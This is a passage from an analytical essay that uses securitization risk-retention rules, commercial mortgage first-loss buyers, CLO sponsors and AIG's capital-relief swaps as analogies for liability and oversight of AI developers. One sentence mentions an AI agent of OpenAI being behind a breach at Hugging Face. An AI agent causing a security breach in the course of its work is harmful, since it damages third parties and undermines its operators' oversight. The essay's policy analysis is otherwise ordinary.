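This kind of exemption resembles the safe harbours in some AI bills. It replaces a financial incentive with a checklist, so its value depends on whether the checklist measures the risk.

### Two stakes of 5%

A sponsor that does have to keep 5% can choose a slice that carries little of the loss. Krahnen and Wilde (2021), in *Skin-in-the-Game in ABS Transactions*, propose measuring retention by the share of expected losses that the sponsor keeps:

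retention = expected loss on the retained slice / expected loss on the whole pool

Their example is a deal with two tranches, a first-loss piece that makes up 5% of the face value and a senior tranche that makes up the rest. The first-loss piece has an expected loss of 21% and the senior tranche 1%, so the expected loss on the whole pool is 2%, or $20 million if the pool is worth $1 billion. A sponsor can hold $50 million of face value as either a vertical slice or the first-loss piece. With the vertical slice, it expects to lose $1 million, or 5% of the pool's expected loss. With the first-loss piece, it expects to lose $10.5 million, or 52.5%.

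The difference between holding a vertical slice and a first-loss slice can be more extreme in real deals. Krahnen and Wilde simulated losses on London Wall 2002-2, a €1.8 billion Deutsche Bank deal based on 264 loans. A 5% vertical slice would have carried 5% of the expected losses, while a first-loss slice with the same face value would have carried 99.86%. The loans were of good quality, and simulated losses almost never exceeded 5% of the pool.

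Krahnen and Wilde conclude that only the first-loss slice gives the sponsor a significant stake, which is true for ordinary losses but not for very large ones. The table shows what each sponsor would lose on the $1 billion pool.

| Loss on the pool | Loss on the vertical slice | Loss on the first-loss slice |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $40 million |
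| $80 million | $4 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $50 million |

The holder of the first-loss slice pays for every dollar of loss up to $50 million and nothing beyond that, whereas the holder of the vertical slice pays five cents of every dollar lost. The judgment-proof developer is like the first-loss holder, since it pays for the first $50 billion of a disaster and nothing after that. If it instead had to pay 5% of all harm, the safety measure that halves the probability of a $200 billion disaster would save it $0.1 billion a year rather than $0.5 billion. But the emergency shutdown that halves the size of the disaster, which currently saves the developer nothing, would also save it $0.1 billion a year.

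Which slice a sponsor prefers to keep depends on its goal. According to Krahnen and Wilde, a bank that securitizes loans to reduce the capital its regulator requires will prefer a vertical slice, because it can then sell most of the junior securities. A car maker's finance company that wants cheap funding will prefer to keep the first-loss piece, because it can then sell the largest possible senior tranche.

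The European Union also requires sponsors to keep 5% and bans transfers and hedging, but it measures the 5% by face value. The American rule uses market value, so a sponsor that keeps the first-loss slice must keep more of it, because those securities sell at a deep discount. European sponsors can also keep a random selection of the loans instead of a slice of the securities. American regulators rejected this option because they feared that sponsors would cherry-pick the loans. Of 117 European deals recorded between 2019 and early 2021, 61.5% used a first-loss slice, 20.5% a random selection and 18% a vertical slice. Of 297 American deals, 46.8% used a first-loss slice, 43.4% a vertical slice and 9.8% a mixture.

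The American figures need a qualification because, in commercial mortgage deals, the rule lets a sponsor meet the requirement by selling the first-loss slice to one or two outside investors, who must examine every loan and keep the slice for at least five years. *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) found that sponsors that chose this slice always sold it to an unaffiliated buyer. In a 2017 deal led by UBS, Société Générale and Natixis, for example, a KKR fund bought the first-loss securities, worth 5.23% of the deal, so the sponsors complied with the rule without retaining anything themselves.

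The sponsor may still have a reason to choose loans carefully after passing the loss to the buyer. The buyer sets its price after studying the loans and can ask the sponsor to remove some of them, so a sponsor with worse loans gets less money.

### Outside money and CLO managers

The exception for majority-owned affiliates mattered most for collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are securitizations of loans to heavily indebted companies. The firms that manage CLOs typically earn fees for choosing loans and have little capital of their own. To meet the rule, many set up a separate company to hold the 5% and invited outsiders to invest in it.

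Regulation RR counts a company as majority-owned if the sponsor has more than 50% of its equity or controls it under accounting rules. The manager of a $500 million CLO needs a $25 million stake. If it holds the stake through a company it owns 51% of, it has to contribute only $12.75 million, or 2.55% of the deal. If that company also borrows $15 million against the stake, its owners need to contribute only $10 million in total, and the manager's share is $5.1 million, or about 1% of the deal. A manager that qualifies through accounting control could contribute even less.

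This arrangement involves no forbidden hedge. The outside investors own part of the company and lose money alongside the manager, and they have some reason to check the manager's work before they invest. Once they have invested, though, the manager loses about half as much from its own carelessness as it would if it owned the whole stake.

The D.C. Circuit's *Loan Syndications and Trading Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018) then released most CLO managers from the rule. The managers' trade association had sued over the wording of section 941, which applies to a firm that organizes a securitization "by selling or transferring assets" to the issuing entity and requires it to "retain" part of the risk. A bank that securitizes its own loans transfers them to the issuing entity, but the manager of an open-market CLO never owns the loans. It raises money from investors and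 then directs the issuing entity to buy loans on the market, usually between 100 and 250 of them. The court held that a firm can't "retain" what it has never had, and that the regulators had wrongly read the word to mean "obtain".

The regulators argued that a manager transfers the loans indirectly, by causing the purchase. The court replied that on this reading, a lawyer or broker who helped with the deal would also be a securitizer. The regulators also warned of a loophole in which a bank could hire an outside manager to "select" loans the bank had already approved, and nobody would have to keep any risk. The court answered that the rule would still apply to that bank, because it would be transferring its own loans through an agent. The court added that Congress had created any loophole that remained.

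The court also doubted that CLOs needed the rule. Managers' pay already depended partly on how the loans performed, and no more than six CLOs had defaulted during the financial crisis, compared with 435 securitizations of other asset-backed securities. Krahnen and Wilde cite a supporting study by Benmelech and colleagues, which found that adverse selection was no worse among corporate loans that went into CLOs than among similar loans that didn't. Still, a fee is a weaker stake than capital, because a manager whose loans fail loses future income but doesn't have to pay anyone back.

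Compliance would have been costly. The regulators had estimated that new CLO formation could fall by 37% if managers with poor access to capital left the market. The ruling struck down the rule only for open-market CLOs, so a bank that packages loans from its own books must still keep 5%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* explains this distinction.

The managers won without changing their business, because the statute tied the duty to a step in the process that they did not perform. AI bills can have the same weakness. The ARCH Act applies to companies that have carried out a very large training run, and it may be unclear whether that includes a company that designs a model and pays an independent firm to train it.

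### Did lenders become more careful?

Commercial mortgages provide the best test because the rule covered only part of the market. Furfine compared loans in deals with a Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantee, which were exempt, with loans in deals without one. His sample contained 62,155 loans securitized between January 2014 and March 2018, including 12,836 in deals without a guarantee. He measured how the gap between the two groups changed when the rule took effect, controlling for the lender, the type and location of the property, and market interest rates.

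Relative to exempt loans, loans subject to the rule shrank by 3.6 percentage points as a share of property value. The properties' income rose by about 26% of the loan payments, which gave borrowers a larger cushion. Both changes suggest more careful lending. But interest rates also rose by 0.47 percentage points, or about $39,000 a year on the median loan without a guarantee, so lenders or sponsors seem to have passed some of the rule's cost on to borrowers.

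The rule also made the first-loss piece much bigger. It averaged 3.4% of face value in 234 deals from 2004 to 2007 and 10.3% in 24 deals under the new rule. The new average is about twice the required 5% because first-loss securities sell for about half their face value. Sponsors hurried to finish deals before the deadline. The median time from making a loan to securitizing it fell from 3.5 months in early 2016 to just over two months in the second half of the year.

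Furfine found no clear difference in loan terms between deals where the sponsor kept a vertical slice and deals where an outside investor bought the first-loss slice. He had only 63 deals to compare, so he could have missed a modest difference. With that caveat, the result suggests that having a buyer examine the loans disciplines a sponsor about as well as having the sponsor keep a stake.

Furfine's evidence on defaults is weaker. Loans under the rule were 4.8 percentage points less likely to be in trouble by June 2018. But few of the loans were old enough to have failed, and only 4.6% of the sample was in trouble. About four-fifths of those borrowers were still paying on time and were only on a watchlist. The published version (Furfine 2020) keeps the conclusion that the loans became safer in ways investors couldn't easily observe.

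This comparison could mislead if something else changed for one group at the same time. Nearly all the guaranteed loans were for apartment buildings, while the other loans also financed hotels, shops and offices. Furfine repeated the analysis for apartment buildings alone and got similar results. He could not follow borrowers who failed to get a securitized loan, and some of the riskiest may have borrowed elsewhere. If so, the pools would have become safer without making lending as a whole safer.

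*The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting* (Sah and Singh, 2025) later used the same kind of comparison on 63,153 loans securitized between 2010 and 2019. It also found smaller loans relative to property values and larger income cushions, but unlike earlier work, it found that interest rates fell. Safer loans should carry lower rates, so the drop doesn't show whether borrowers paid for the rule.

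Agarwal and colleagues also compared guaranteed deals with ordinary ones, and found a lower probability of default after the reform, a longer wait before securitization, and less shopping for favourable credit ratings. In a study of ten large banks that arrange these deals, they found that the rule can slow the banks' lending growth. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from banks doing less business, which is how Trout expects AI developers to respond to very large liabilities.

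Flynn and colleagues examined 206 commercial mortgage deals from January 2017 to September 2018 and found that, wherever the documents gave a figure, sponsors kept the legal minimum or barely more. They also judged the minimum to be strict. In deals with many borrowers, it was equivalent to about 10% of face value, and among deals issued from 2000 to 2016, only those from 2008 had lost more than that by the end of 2017. In Europe, by contrast, sponsors kept an average of 9.1% and a median of 7% in the 72 deals for which Krahnen and Wilde could find the amount.

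A uniform minimum makes the size of the first-loss piece less informative to investors. Furfine shows that before the crisis, sponsors with riskier pools tended to have larger first-loss pieces. Under the rule, nearly every first-loss piece is between 10.0% and 10.6% of face value. Flynn and colleagues argue that sponsors now signal quality through the type of slice retained. In their model, a sponsor that knows its loans are good chooses the first-loss slice, because that slice gains the most from good loans. Consistent with this, investors accepted yields 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points lower in such deals, and 0.6 to 1 point lower on the riskiest securities that still had an investment-grade rating. The first-loss buyer's scrutiny could also explain this pattern. The published version of the paper, *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank* (Flynn, Ghent and colleagues,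 2020), also found the rule both binding and strict.

*The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020) uses 24 million quarterly observations of securitized European home loans to examine what happens after a loan is made. Banks were more likely to update a loan's rating or revalue the house behind it when they had kept a share of the risk. Loans in these deals were also less likely to stop performing, spent less time in arrears and recovered more often after a default. Other differences between deals with and without retention may explain some of the better performance. But revaluing a house is something the bank does, so it is closer to direct evidence of care than a low default rate is.

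The economist Paul Willen is more sceptical of the rule's premise. In a 2014 paper that Furfine cites, he argues that financial firms made the crisis worse partly because they had kept too much exposure to property, and that a retention rule would have increased that exposure. If he is right, many of these firms had a lot to lose and still misjudged the risk. A retention rule can make a firm examine a danger more carefully, but it can't help much if the firm is confident that the danger doesn't exist.

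None of these studies observes forbidden hedging directly. They use loan terms, deal documents, prices and repayment records, none of which would show a private swap between a sponsor and a hedge fund. The safer lending suggests that sponsors did not hedge away all of the rule's effect, but it can't show that they obeyed the ban, because outside first-loss buyers would have demanded better loans whether or not sponsors obeyed it. A large stake also doesn't rule out other ways of moving losses. For example, *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (2025) reports that sponsors of commercial property CLOs buy troubled loans back at full price.

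European supervision also reveals little about retention. Krahnen and Wilde had to collect the size of each stake by hand from offering documents because the official records omitted it. For the 261 private deals on the official list, they found no retention information. The private firms that verify European deals fill in a form for each one, using the offering document and discussions with the sponsor, but nobody checks the information on the form. Krahnen and Wilde conclude that compliance is difficult to audit and ultimately depends on trust in the sponsor and its reputation.

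## First-loss stakes in commercial mortgage securities

Before Regulation RR, no American law required anyone to keep a share of a commercial mortgage deal. By custom, sponsors sold the first-loss piece to specialist investors. The other investors relied on these specialists to examine the loans, because the specialists would take the first losses. From about 2004, many investors bought first-loss pieces to resell them, and the others in the deal couldn't see how much of the risk those buyers still held.

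### How first-loss buyers screened loans

The median commercial mortgage deal contains 53 large loans, whereas a pool of home loans contains thousands of small ones, so a few defaults can do serious damage to a commercial deal. *The Commercial Real Estate Bubble* (Levitin and Wachter, 2013) describes how the first-loss buyer guarded against this. The sponsor showed the pool to rating agencies for rough guidance and then invited bids for the first-loss piece, which traders call the B-piece. The winning bidder investigated the pool and sometimes insisted that the sponsor remove particular loans. The agencies issued ratings and the sponsor offered the safer tranches to other investors only after these steps.

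Removing a loan was expensive for the sponsor, typically an investment bank that had bought the loans with borrowed money, because it had to keep financing a loan that an expert had just rejected. There were few B-piece buyers before 2004, so a sponsor that disliked one buyer's demands had few others to turn to. Levitin and Wachter conclude that the threat of removal made sponsors choose loans carefully, and that riskier loans stayed on lenders' own books.

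### Resale through CDOs

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools securities from earlier securitizations and sells new tranches backed by them. B-piece buyers had used CDOs since 1999 to finance pieces they meant to keep. In 2004, a new group of buyers with little experience of commercial property began to outbid them for B-pieces to repackage into CDOs.

ARCap, a real estate investment trust, described the change in an open letter that October, which Levitin and Wachter quote. Buyers who used to hold B-pieces for the long term now needed the loans to stay out of trouble only until the CDO sale. ARCap wrote that the sale proceeds and the fees for managing troubled loans left these buyers with "no investment at risk". American Banker's *B-Piece Buyers in Gatekeeper Role Key to Reviving CMBS*, an opinion article, makes the same complaint about buyers after 2005.

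Whether a buyer plans to keep a first-loss piece affects its incentive to screen the loans. Suppose it pays $20 million for the piece, and spending $0.5 million on examining the loans would cut the piece's expected losses by $2 million. If the buyer plans to keep the piece, it gains a net $1.5 million by examining them. If it plans to sell within six months to CDO investors who can't tell whether it examined the loans, it will get the same price either way and lose the $0.5 million it spends on examining them.

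CDO managers could in principle have done the screening instead. Much of their pay depended on the CDO's performance, but they collected it as income came in. Many risky loans pay interest for years before they default, so a manager could earn most of its fees before the losses occurred. Managers also didn't need to invest any of their own money in the CDO.

Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019) tested whether the resales hurt investors in the more senior tranches of the original deals in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*. They measured how much of each first-loss piece went to CDOs, including CDOs affiliated with the seller, and whether the more senior tranches eventually defaulted. Those tranches were significantly more likely to default when first-loss investors kept less of their piece.

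Sales within 12 months of the original deal accounted for the entire effect. This timing fits the incentive explanation, because a buyer that sold within a year probably already expected to sell when it chose which loans to reject. A buyer that sold four years later is less likely to have made that choice with a sale in mind.

Another possible explanation is that buyers learned which pools were bad and sold their stakes in those first, so that bad loans caused the sales and not the other way round. Ashcraft and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that some first-loss investors had better access to CDO funding than others, and the result held up. If an investor's access is unrelated to the quality of a particular pool, it works a little like a random push to sell.

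The investors with the best access may also have been the least competent, which weakens this argument. Levitin and Wachter regard the new buyers' lack of expertise as the main problem, made worse by their weak incentives. The two are hard to separate, because a buyer that knows little about property can afford to outbid an expert only if it doesn't expect to bear the losses. The difference still matters for policy, because a ban on resale would give buyers a reason to examine loans but not the expertise to do it.

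Lending standards clearly fell in these years. Interest-only loans, which leave the whole debt outstanding until the loan matures, rose from 47% of securitized commercial mortgages in 2004 to 86% in 2007. Some lenders counted rent from leases not yet signed. Reported loan-to-value ratios stayed steady only because property prices had risen so much, and the rating agencies' more cautious estimates of those ratios got worse. Investors nonetheless accepted a smaller premium for the risk.

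Resale was only one cause of the losses that followed. Levitin and Wachter cite research by Stanton and Wallace, who found that rating agencies had let the cushion beneath senior tranches become too thin. If the cushion had stayed at its 2000 level, senior investors in most deals would have lost nothing. A thinner cushion would have raised senior defaults even if every buyer had kept its stake. But it can't easily explain why defaults were more common in deals whose buyers had sold early, unless those deals also had thinner cushions.

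In discussing the post-crisis rules, the Philadelphia Fed's *Skin in the Game in the CMBS Market* (2018) asks why investors didn't insist on a stake themselves if it matters so much. Part of the answer is that they thought the B-piece buyer held one. They could have known about the practice of resale, since ARCap addressed its letter to them, but they couldn't observe how much of the first loss the buyer in a particular deal still carried. A sale to an affiliated CDO may not even have looked like a sale. Investors can't demand a higher return from deals with no stake behind them if they can't tell which deals those are.

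Regulation RR's five-year holding period for outside first-loss buyers is much longer than the 12 months in which Ashcraft and colleagues found the damage.

### Sponsors that keep 18%

Commercial property CLOs seem to have solved this problem. Their sponsors make loans, usually at a floating rate for three years, to owners who are renovating a building or finding tenants, and then securitize the loans. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* covers 198 of these deals from 2013 to 2024, worth $143 billion. The sponsors kept all the shares and every tranche rated below investment grade, which together averaged about 18% of the deal.

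Sponsors keep this much mainly for tax reasons. Most deals use a subsidiary of a real estate investment trust, which lets the sponsor modify or replace loans without making the deal liable for corporate tax. Tax lawyers won't certify the riskiest tranches as debt, so the trust has to own them. The sponsor therefore has far more at risk than the 5% minimum, and the study shows no sign of a secret sale. But the sponsor also has a lot of control over when a loss appears in the deal's accounts.

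The accounts matter because of the overcollateralization test, which divides the value of the loans by the amount owed to outside investors. If the ratio falls below a threshold, commonly 1.20, interest that would have gone to the sponsor repays senior investors instead, and the sponsor can't add new loans until the deal passes the test again.

A deal can start out close to failing the test. If the pool is worth $1 billion and outsiders hold $820 million of the securities, the ratio of the two is 1.22, and a write-down of just over $16 million would bring it below the 1.20 minimum. The test counts a modified loan at no more than 90% of the building's latest appraised value. A $40 million loan on a building reappraised at $30 million would count as $27 million, so two such loans would reduce the pool by $26 million and make the deal fail.

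The sponsor can avoid this by delaying the reappraisal or by buying the loan out of the pool at par, the full amount the borrower owes. It can also change a loan's terms before the borrower misses payments, and some of these changes don't count as modifications for the test.

### Why a buyout at par is not a hedge

Suppose the building behind the $40 million loan is really worth only $30 million. If the deal sells the building, it loses $10 million, and the sponsor bears that loss because it holds the first-loss piece. If the sponsor buys the loan for $40 million, it owns something worth $30 million and has still lost $10 million. The sponsor has no hedge in either case, because nobody has paid it anything. The study calls a sponsor's control of servicing an "operational hedge", but that control protects only the flow of cash to the sponsor's stake and the deal's apparent performance.

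The sponsor therefore still has an incentive to lend carefully. A buyout can cost the sponsor more than the rules require, because it then bears losses beyond its 18% stake that would otherwise fall on outside investors.

But the sponsor has no duty to buy bad loans, so it can stop supporting a deal once its stake is no longer worth protecting. Buyouts also depend on credit. Lenders typically finance 50% to 75% of the price of a non-performing loan, and they may offer less in a crisis, when sponsors have the most loans to buy. Outside investors could then discover all at once how bad the loans are.

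Until that happens, the records look good. In the 112 completed deals with data, the sponsors' shares earned an average of 23.6% a year. They outperformed the S&P 500 by 23% over the life of the investment, but this excludes deals still open, many of them from the 2021–2022 peak, and whatever the sponsors lost on loans they had bought back. Agencies downgraded only 30 of 1,170 rated bonds between March 2020 and August 2025.

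Between 2019 and 2024, the share of loans behind on payments rose from 0.6% to 12.6% in deals with a fixed pool, and from 1.2% to 8.4% in deals whose manager could replace loans. By 2024, at least half the loans in both groups were on properties that didn't earn enough to cover the interest, before counting payments from the borrowers' interest-rate insurance. Yet only 21 deals in this market had ever failed the overcollateralization test or a similar test of interest income.

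One deal from the lender Arbor Realty Trust shows how much can depend on an appraisal. By June 2025, Arbor's 2021-FL4 deal had modified 42 of its 59 loans, which made up 77.5% of a $1.66 billion pool. The accounts listed only five appraisal reductions, totaling $18.5 million. The study roughly estimates the ratio at 1.21, so about $8 million more in reductions would have made the deal fail.

The study estimates that reappraising every modified loan would have produced reductions of about $277 million, which implies a ratio of about 1.02. This assumes that buyers would pay a price at which the properties' income gives a 6% return. At a 5% return, which would mean higher property values, the reductions would still be about $75 million, far more than the deal could absorb. Arbor had a strong financial reason to delay appraisals, but this evidence doesn't prove that it did so on purpose.

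### Who decides that a loan has failed

A deal has one servicer for routine payments and a special servicer for troubled loans. The sponsor's group filled both roles in 20% of the deals and only the special servicer's role in another 24%. When the manager wants to change a loan's terms outside the normal process, the special servicer must agree that this type of change is permitted. A special servicer affiliated with the sponsor is unlikely to check this independently.

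*Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* follows 8,116 loans to the first major event for each: a clean repayment, a buyout of a distressed loan, a modification or a default. A quarter of the loans ended in distressed buyouts. The table covers only deals whose manager could replace loans. It compares those in which the sponsor controlled both servicers with those in which it controlled neither. A figure of 0.20 means the event built up at about a fifth of the rate, after controlling for property type, loan size and other differences.

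| First event | All sponsors | Excluding Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean repayment | 2.77 | 2.48 |
| Distressed buyout | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Modification | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Default | 0.20 | 0.58 |

When the sponsor controls the servicing, default is less often the first event for a loan, whether or not Arbor's deals are included. Modifications are more common with Arbor's deals included, but less common without them. Buyouts are no more common overall, although the study's conclusion suggests that they are. They are more common only in deals where an unusually large share of the loans is in distress, which is when a sponsor has the most reason to keep losses out of the accounts. In those deals, buyouts occur at about 1.7 times the rate in comparable deals with independent servicers.

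A low default rate could also mean that these sponsors know their borrowers well and rescue loans that an outsider would let fail. The high rate of clean repayment supports this explanation, but the outcomes of modified loans don't, because many modifications seem to have postponed the problem. Across all the deals, only 10% of modified loans were later repaid without distress, while sponsors bought out 42% in distress and 47% were still outstanding.

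Control over troubled loans can also harm investors more directly. In *CMBS and Conflicts of Interest*, Wong studied four special servicers in ordinary commercial mortgage deals. The servicers' new owners had links to firms that bought distressed property or sold services. After the change of ownership, loss rates on the loans the servicers liquidated rose by 8 percentage points, or about $2.3 billion. The servicers' affiliates could profit at the investors' expense, whereas a CLO sponsor that pays par for a loan takes the loss itself.

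### A developer that investigates its own incidents

An AI developer could keep its whole stake, buy no hedge and still do what these sponsors do. It usually holds the logs, employs the people who understand the model, and decides whether an event was a model failure, a customer's mistake or deliberate misuse. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agent even with that access, and an outsider without the logs might never find the source of such a breach.

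The closest equivalent of a buyout at par is a generous private settlement. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the injuries come to $50 million and the punitive damages for the near miss to $10 billion. If the developer settles confidentially with the victims for $500 million, they receive ten times their losses, but no court considers what the accident revealed about the risk of a catastrophe. With a 10% chance of such an accident each year, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion a year to $50 million. A safety measure that halves the risk then saves the developer $25 million a year instead of $500 million.

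Insurance has a similar weakness if the insurer relies on incident reports from the developer to judge how safe the developer is. A developer that quietly pays small claims itself will look safer than it is. In the earlier example of full cover, a developer that only appeared to have adopted the safety measure would save $2 billion a year in premiums without spending the $1 billion that the measure costs.

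Concealment is much harder after a disaster that kills hundreds of people, so strict liability for such a disaster depends less on the developer's own records. Those records could still decide a case near the threshold, such as the earlier example of two accidents that qualify under the ARCH Act only if their deaths are added together. If the developer's investigation blamed the second accident on a hospital's staff, and nobody could check that finding, the act would not apply.

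For CLOs, the study recommends defining modifications, defaults and the events that trigger a reappraisal more clearly. It also recommends giving an independent adviser more power to block transactions in which the sponsor has a conflict of interest. Equivalent rules for AI would set a fixed definition of a reportable incident, give an outside investigator access to the logs and the authority to classify incidents, and require developers to report settlements to the insurer and the regulator.

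## AIG's swaps and bank capital rules

Bank capital rules also make firms keep money at risk. Regulation RR bans sponsors from hedging their required stake, but capital rules let a bank operate with less of its shareholders' money if it buys protection on its loans. Before the 2008 crisis, banks, mostly European, bought hundreds of billions of dollars of this protection from the American insurer AIG, which then needed a government rescue.

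### How protection reduces required capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. If a bank funds €100 million of loans with €92 million of borrowed money and €8 million of capital, the loans can lose €8 million in value before its creditors lose anything. A capital requirement is therefore a minimum-asset rule whose minimum rises with the bank's business.

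The first Basel accord, which applied in Europe until the end of 2007, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their loans, with each loan first multiplied by a risk weight. The weight was 100% for an ordinary company loan and typically 20% for a claim on another bank. A bank that bought protection from another bank could apply the seller's weight to the protected loan, so its capital requirement on a €100 million company loan fell from €8 million to €1.6 million.

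Habayeb (2008) explains in *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memo, that the accord treated protection on the riskier layers of a loan pool the same as protection on the "super senior" layer, which loses money last. Suppose a bank needs €80 million of capital for a €1 billion pool of company loans. It keeps the first €200 million of losses and buys protection on the other €800 million. Under a simplified version of the rule, it now needs €16 million for the part it kept and €12.8 million for the protected part, or €28.8 million in all.

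If the loans then lose €50 million, the protection pays nothing, because losses haven't reached €200 million. The original €80 million of capital would have absorbed the loss. But if the bank has paid the other €51.2 million out to its shareholders, the loss exceeds the remaining capital behind the pool by €21.2 million. The protection has therefore removed most of the bank's capital requirement while covering almost none of its likely losses.

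AIG defended such deals by arguing that the accord required too much capital for safe loans. The company loans behind its swaps had a historical loss rate of 0.01%, and AIG owed nothing until losses reached, on average, 24.7% of the pool. The second Basel accord later reduced the requirement for super senior layers, which supports AIG's view.

### AIG's $379 billion of capital-relief swaps

AIG sold the protection as credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and pays if particular loans or securities default. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold them through Banque AIG, a French bank it owned, so that buyers could use a bank's risk weight.

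In its annual report for 2007, AIG (2008) confirmed the often-repeated figure of $379 billion for these swaps and stated that they provided "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". The figure is the notional amount, meaning the value of the loans that AIG had promised to protect. The report also separates these swaps from the rest of AIG's super senior portfolio at the end of 2007:

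| What the swaps covered | Notional amount | Loss in value AIG recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans, mainly for capital relief | $230 billion | None |
| Prime home loans, mainly for capital relief | $149 billion | None |
| Corporate debt and CLOs | $70 billion | $0.2 billion |
| CDOs backed by mixed assets, many including subprime mortgages | $78 billion | $11.2 billion |

The CDO swaps made up 15% of the portfolio and 98% of the recorded loss.

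The zeros are AIG's own valuation, and Habayeb wrote his memo to justify it, but later figures support him. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, AIG (2009) reported that $192.6 billion of the capital-relief swaps remained in March 2009. None of the remaining pools had lost more than 2.2%, and AIG had to pay only when losses passed a threshold of about 7.5% or higher. AIG valued its liability on the swaps at $393 million and expected to make no payments for loan losses.

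The buyers' behaviour also suggests that they cared little about the payout. In the first two months of 2008, banks cancelled or began cancelling $54 billion of the swaps, although protection had become much more expensive elsewhere. The new accord was making the swaps unnecessary for meeting capital rules, so the banks gave up cheap protection to save the fee. One cancelled swap covered the company loans with the highest default rate in the portfolio, 5.1%.

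According to Habayeb, the fee depended mainly on how much capital relief the bank would get, how badly the bank needed it, and how well AIG negotiated. The fee had little to do with risk. In December 2007, the German lender Hypo Real Estate paid 0.30% a year because it was short of capital. At that rate, the bank in the example would pay €2.4 million a year to release €51.2 million of capital. That is 4.7% of the amount released, probably less than its shareholders would want for supplying the money.

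A bank that lent more carefully therefore had no reason to expect a lower fee. In most cases AIG couldn't have checked individual borrowers, since the banks withheld borrowers' names for all the home loan pools and most of the company loan pools. At the start, AIG did exclude loans it considered risky. The banks also still had a reason to lend carefully, because they usually had to bear the losses below AIG's layer themselves or find someone else who would.

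### What stood behind AIG's promise

When a swap seller posts collateral, it hands over cash or securities that the buyer can keep if the seller defaults. AIG had posted almost none for the capital-relief swaps. Only 17 of the swaps had active collateral agreements in February 2008, and no buyer had demanded collateral under those agreements by the end of 2007. BNP, a French bank, then demanded $51 million in collateral on one swap and $69 million on another. It had asked for collateral terms because its exposure to AIG was growing, so at least one buyer worried about whether AIG could pay.

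The other buyers relied mainly on AIG's reputation. The parent company, which had an AAA credit rating until 2005, guaranteed its subsidiary's debts. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that regulators could have required AIG to hold adequate capital if the law had treated its swaps as insurance contracts. In its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007), the Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's federal supervisor, called the risk of the super senior portfolio low because the loans were diversified. The portfolio had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in the year to March 2007.

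AIG ran out of cash because of mortgages. Many of its CDO swaps required it to post collateral when the CDOs fell in value, even if they hadn't defaulted. By the end of July 2008, according to AIG, collateral calls on those swaps had reached $16.1 billion. AIG had also lent out its life insurance companies' securities and invested the cash it received in mortgage securities. The borrowers could ask for their cash back at short notice, and by September about $40 billion of these investments were worth only $23.5 billion.

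The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the bailout for Congress, traces the collapse to these two businesses. AIG had over $1 trillion in assets, but its insurance companies couldn't raise enough cash in time, either from their operations or by selling assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also describes a weakness in some contracts, which entitled buyers to more collateral if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Such a clause protects the buyers that collect first, but the seller must provide cash when it is least able to raise it.

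The capital-relief swaps didn't cause the crisis, but the banks that bought them would have suffered if AIG had failed. In the example, the bank needs €6.4 million less capital for each €100 million of company loans it protects. At that rate, AIG's swaps on $230 billion of company loans had released almost $15 billion of capital. If AIG had failed in September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers collapsed, banks whose swaps were still running would have had to replace their share of that capital, even if every borrower was still paying.

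Public money prevented this. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid first, as *AIG Remains in TARP* recounts, and the Treasury followed from its bailout fund. *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), a document from the commission's hearings, puts the assistance at about $130 billion, out of a maximum commitment of $182 billion. AIG repaid the New York Fed's credit facility in January 2011, in a deal that left the Treasury with about 92% of AIG's shares. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2012, and the government as a whole recovered more than it had spent.

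Even so, taxpayers had carried the risk that AIG would fail, while the banks had paid their fees to AIG. If buyers expect the government to rescue a large seller, they have less reason to check whether it can pay or to prefer a safer one.

### Synthetic risk transfers today

Banks still buy protection to reduce their capital requirements. They now usually do this through synthetic risk transfers (SRTs), in which a bank keeps a pool of loans on its books and pays investors to bear part of the losses. *Recycling Risk* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cortes and colleagues, counts over $1 trillion of loans and other assets in such deals since 2016. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the amount under protection at almost €800 billion at the end of 2024. *Global SRT Market Overview 2025* (Joulia-Paris and Saary-Littman,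 2026) reports that banks issued a record volume in 2025.

Most investors now pay in advance, which is the important change since AIG. A deal is funded if investors hand over cash or other high-quality collateral for the full amount they could owe, and unfunded if they only promise to pay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) reports that 85% to 90% of American deals and all British deals so far are funded. Unfunded deals in the euro area mostly involve credit insurers or public bodies such as development banks.

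Capital rules encourage banks to have the seller put up the money in advance. If a bank relies on an unfunded promise, it must hold capital against the chance that the seller will default, which reduces the capital relief it gets from the deal. Some countries give relief for an unfunded deal only if the seller has a strong credit rating or is a type of institution that regulators consider safe. Today's investors are typically credit funds, hedge funds or pension funds, and few banks could get much relief from a hedge fund's unfunded promise.

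The Basel Committee illustrates a funded deal with a €2 billion pool that would normally need €88 million of capital. The bank bears the first 1% of losses, investors bear the next 8%, and the bank bears the rest. It must hold capital for the full €20 million first-loss piece and another €21.8 million for the senior part, so its requirement falls to €41.8 million. But the investors have put up €160 million in cash, so about €202 million is now available to absorb losses, more than twice as much as before. If 5% of the pool is lost, the bank pays €20 million and the investors' cash covers the other €80 million. In the earlier example, a 5% loss used up the bank's reduced capital and AIG's swap paid nothing.

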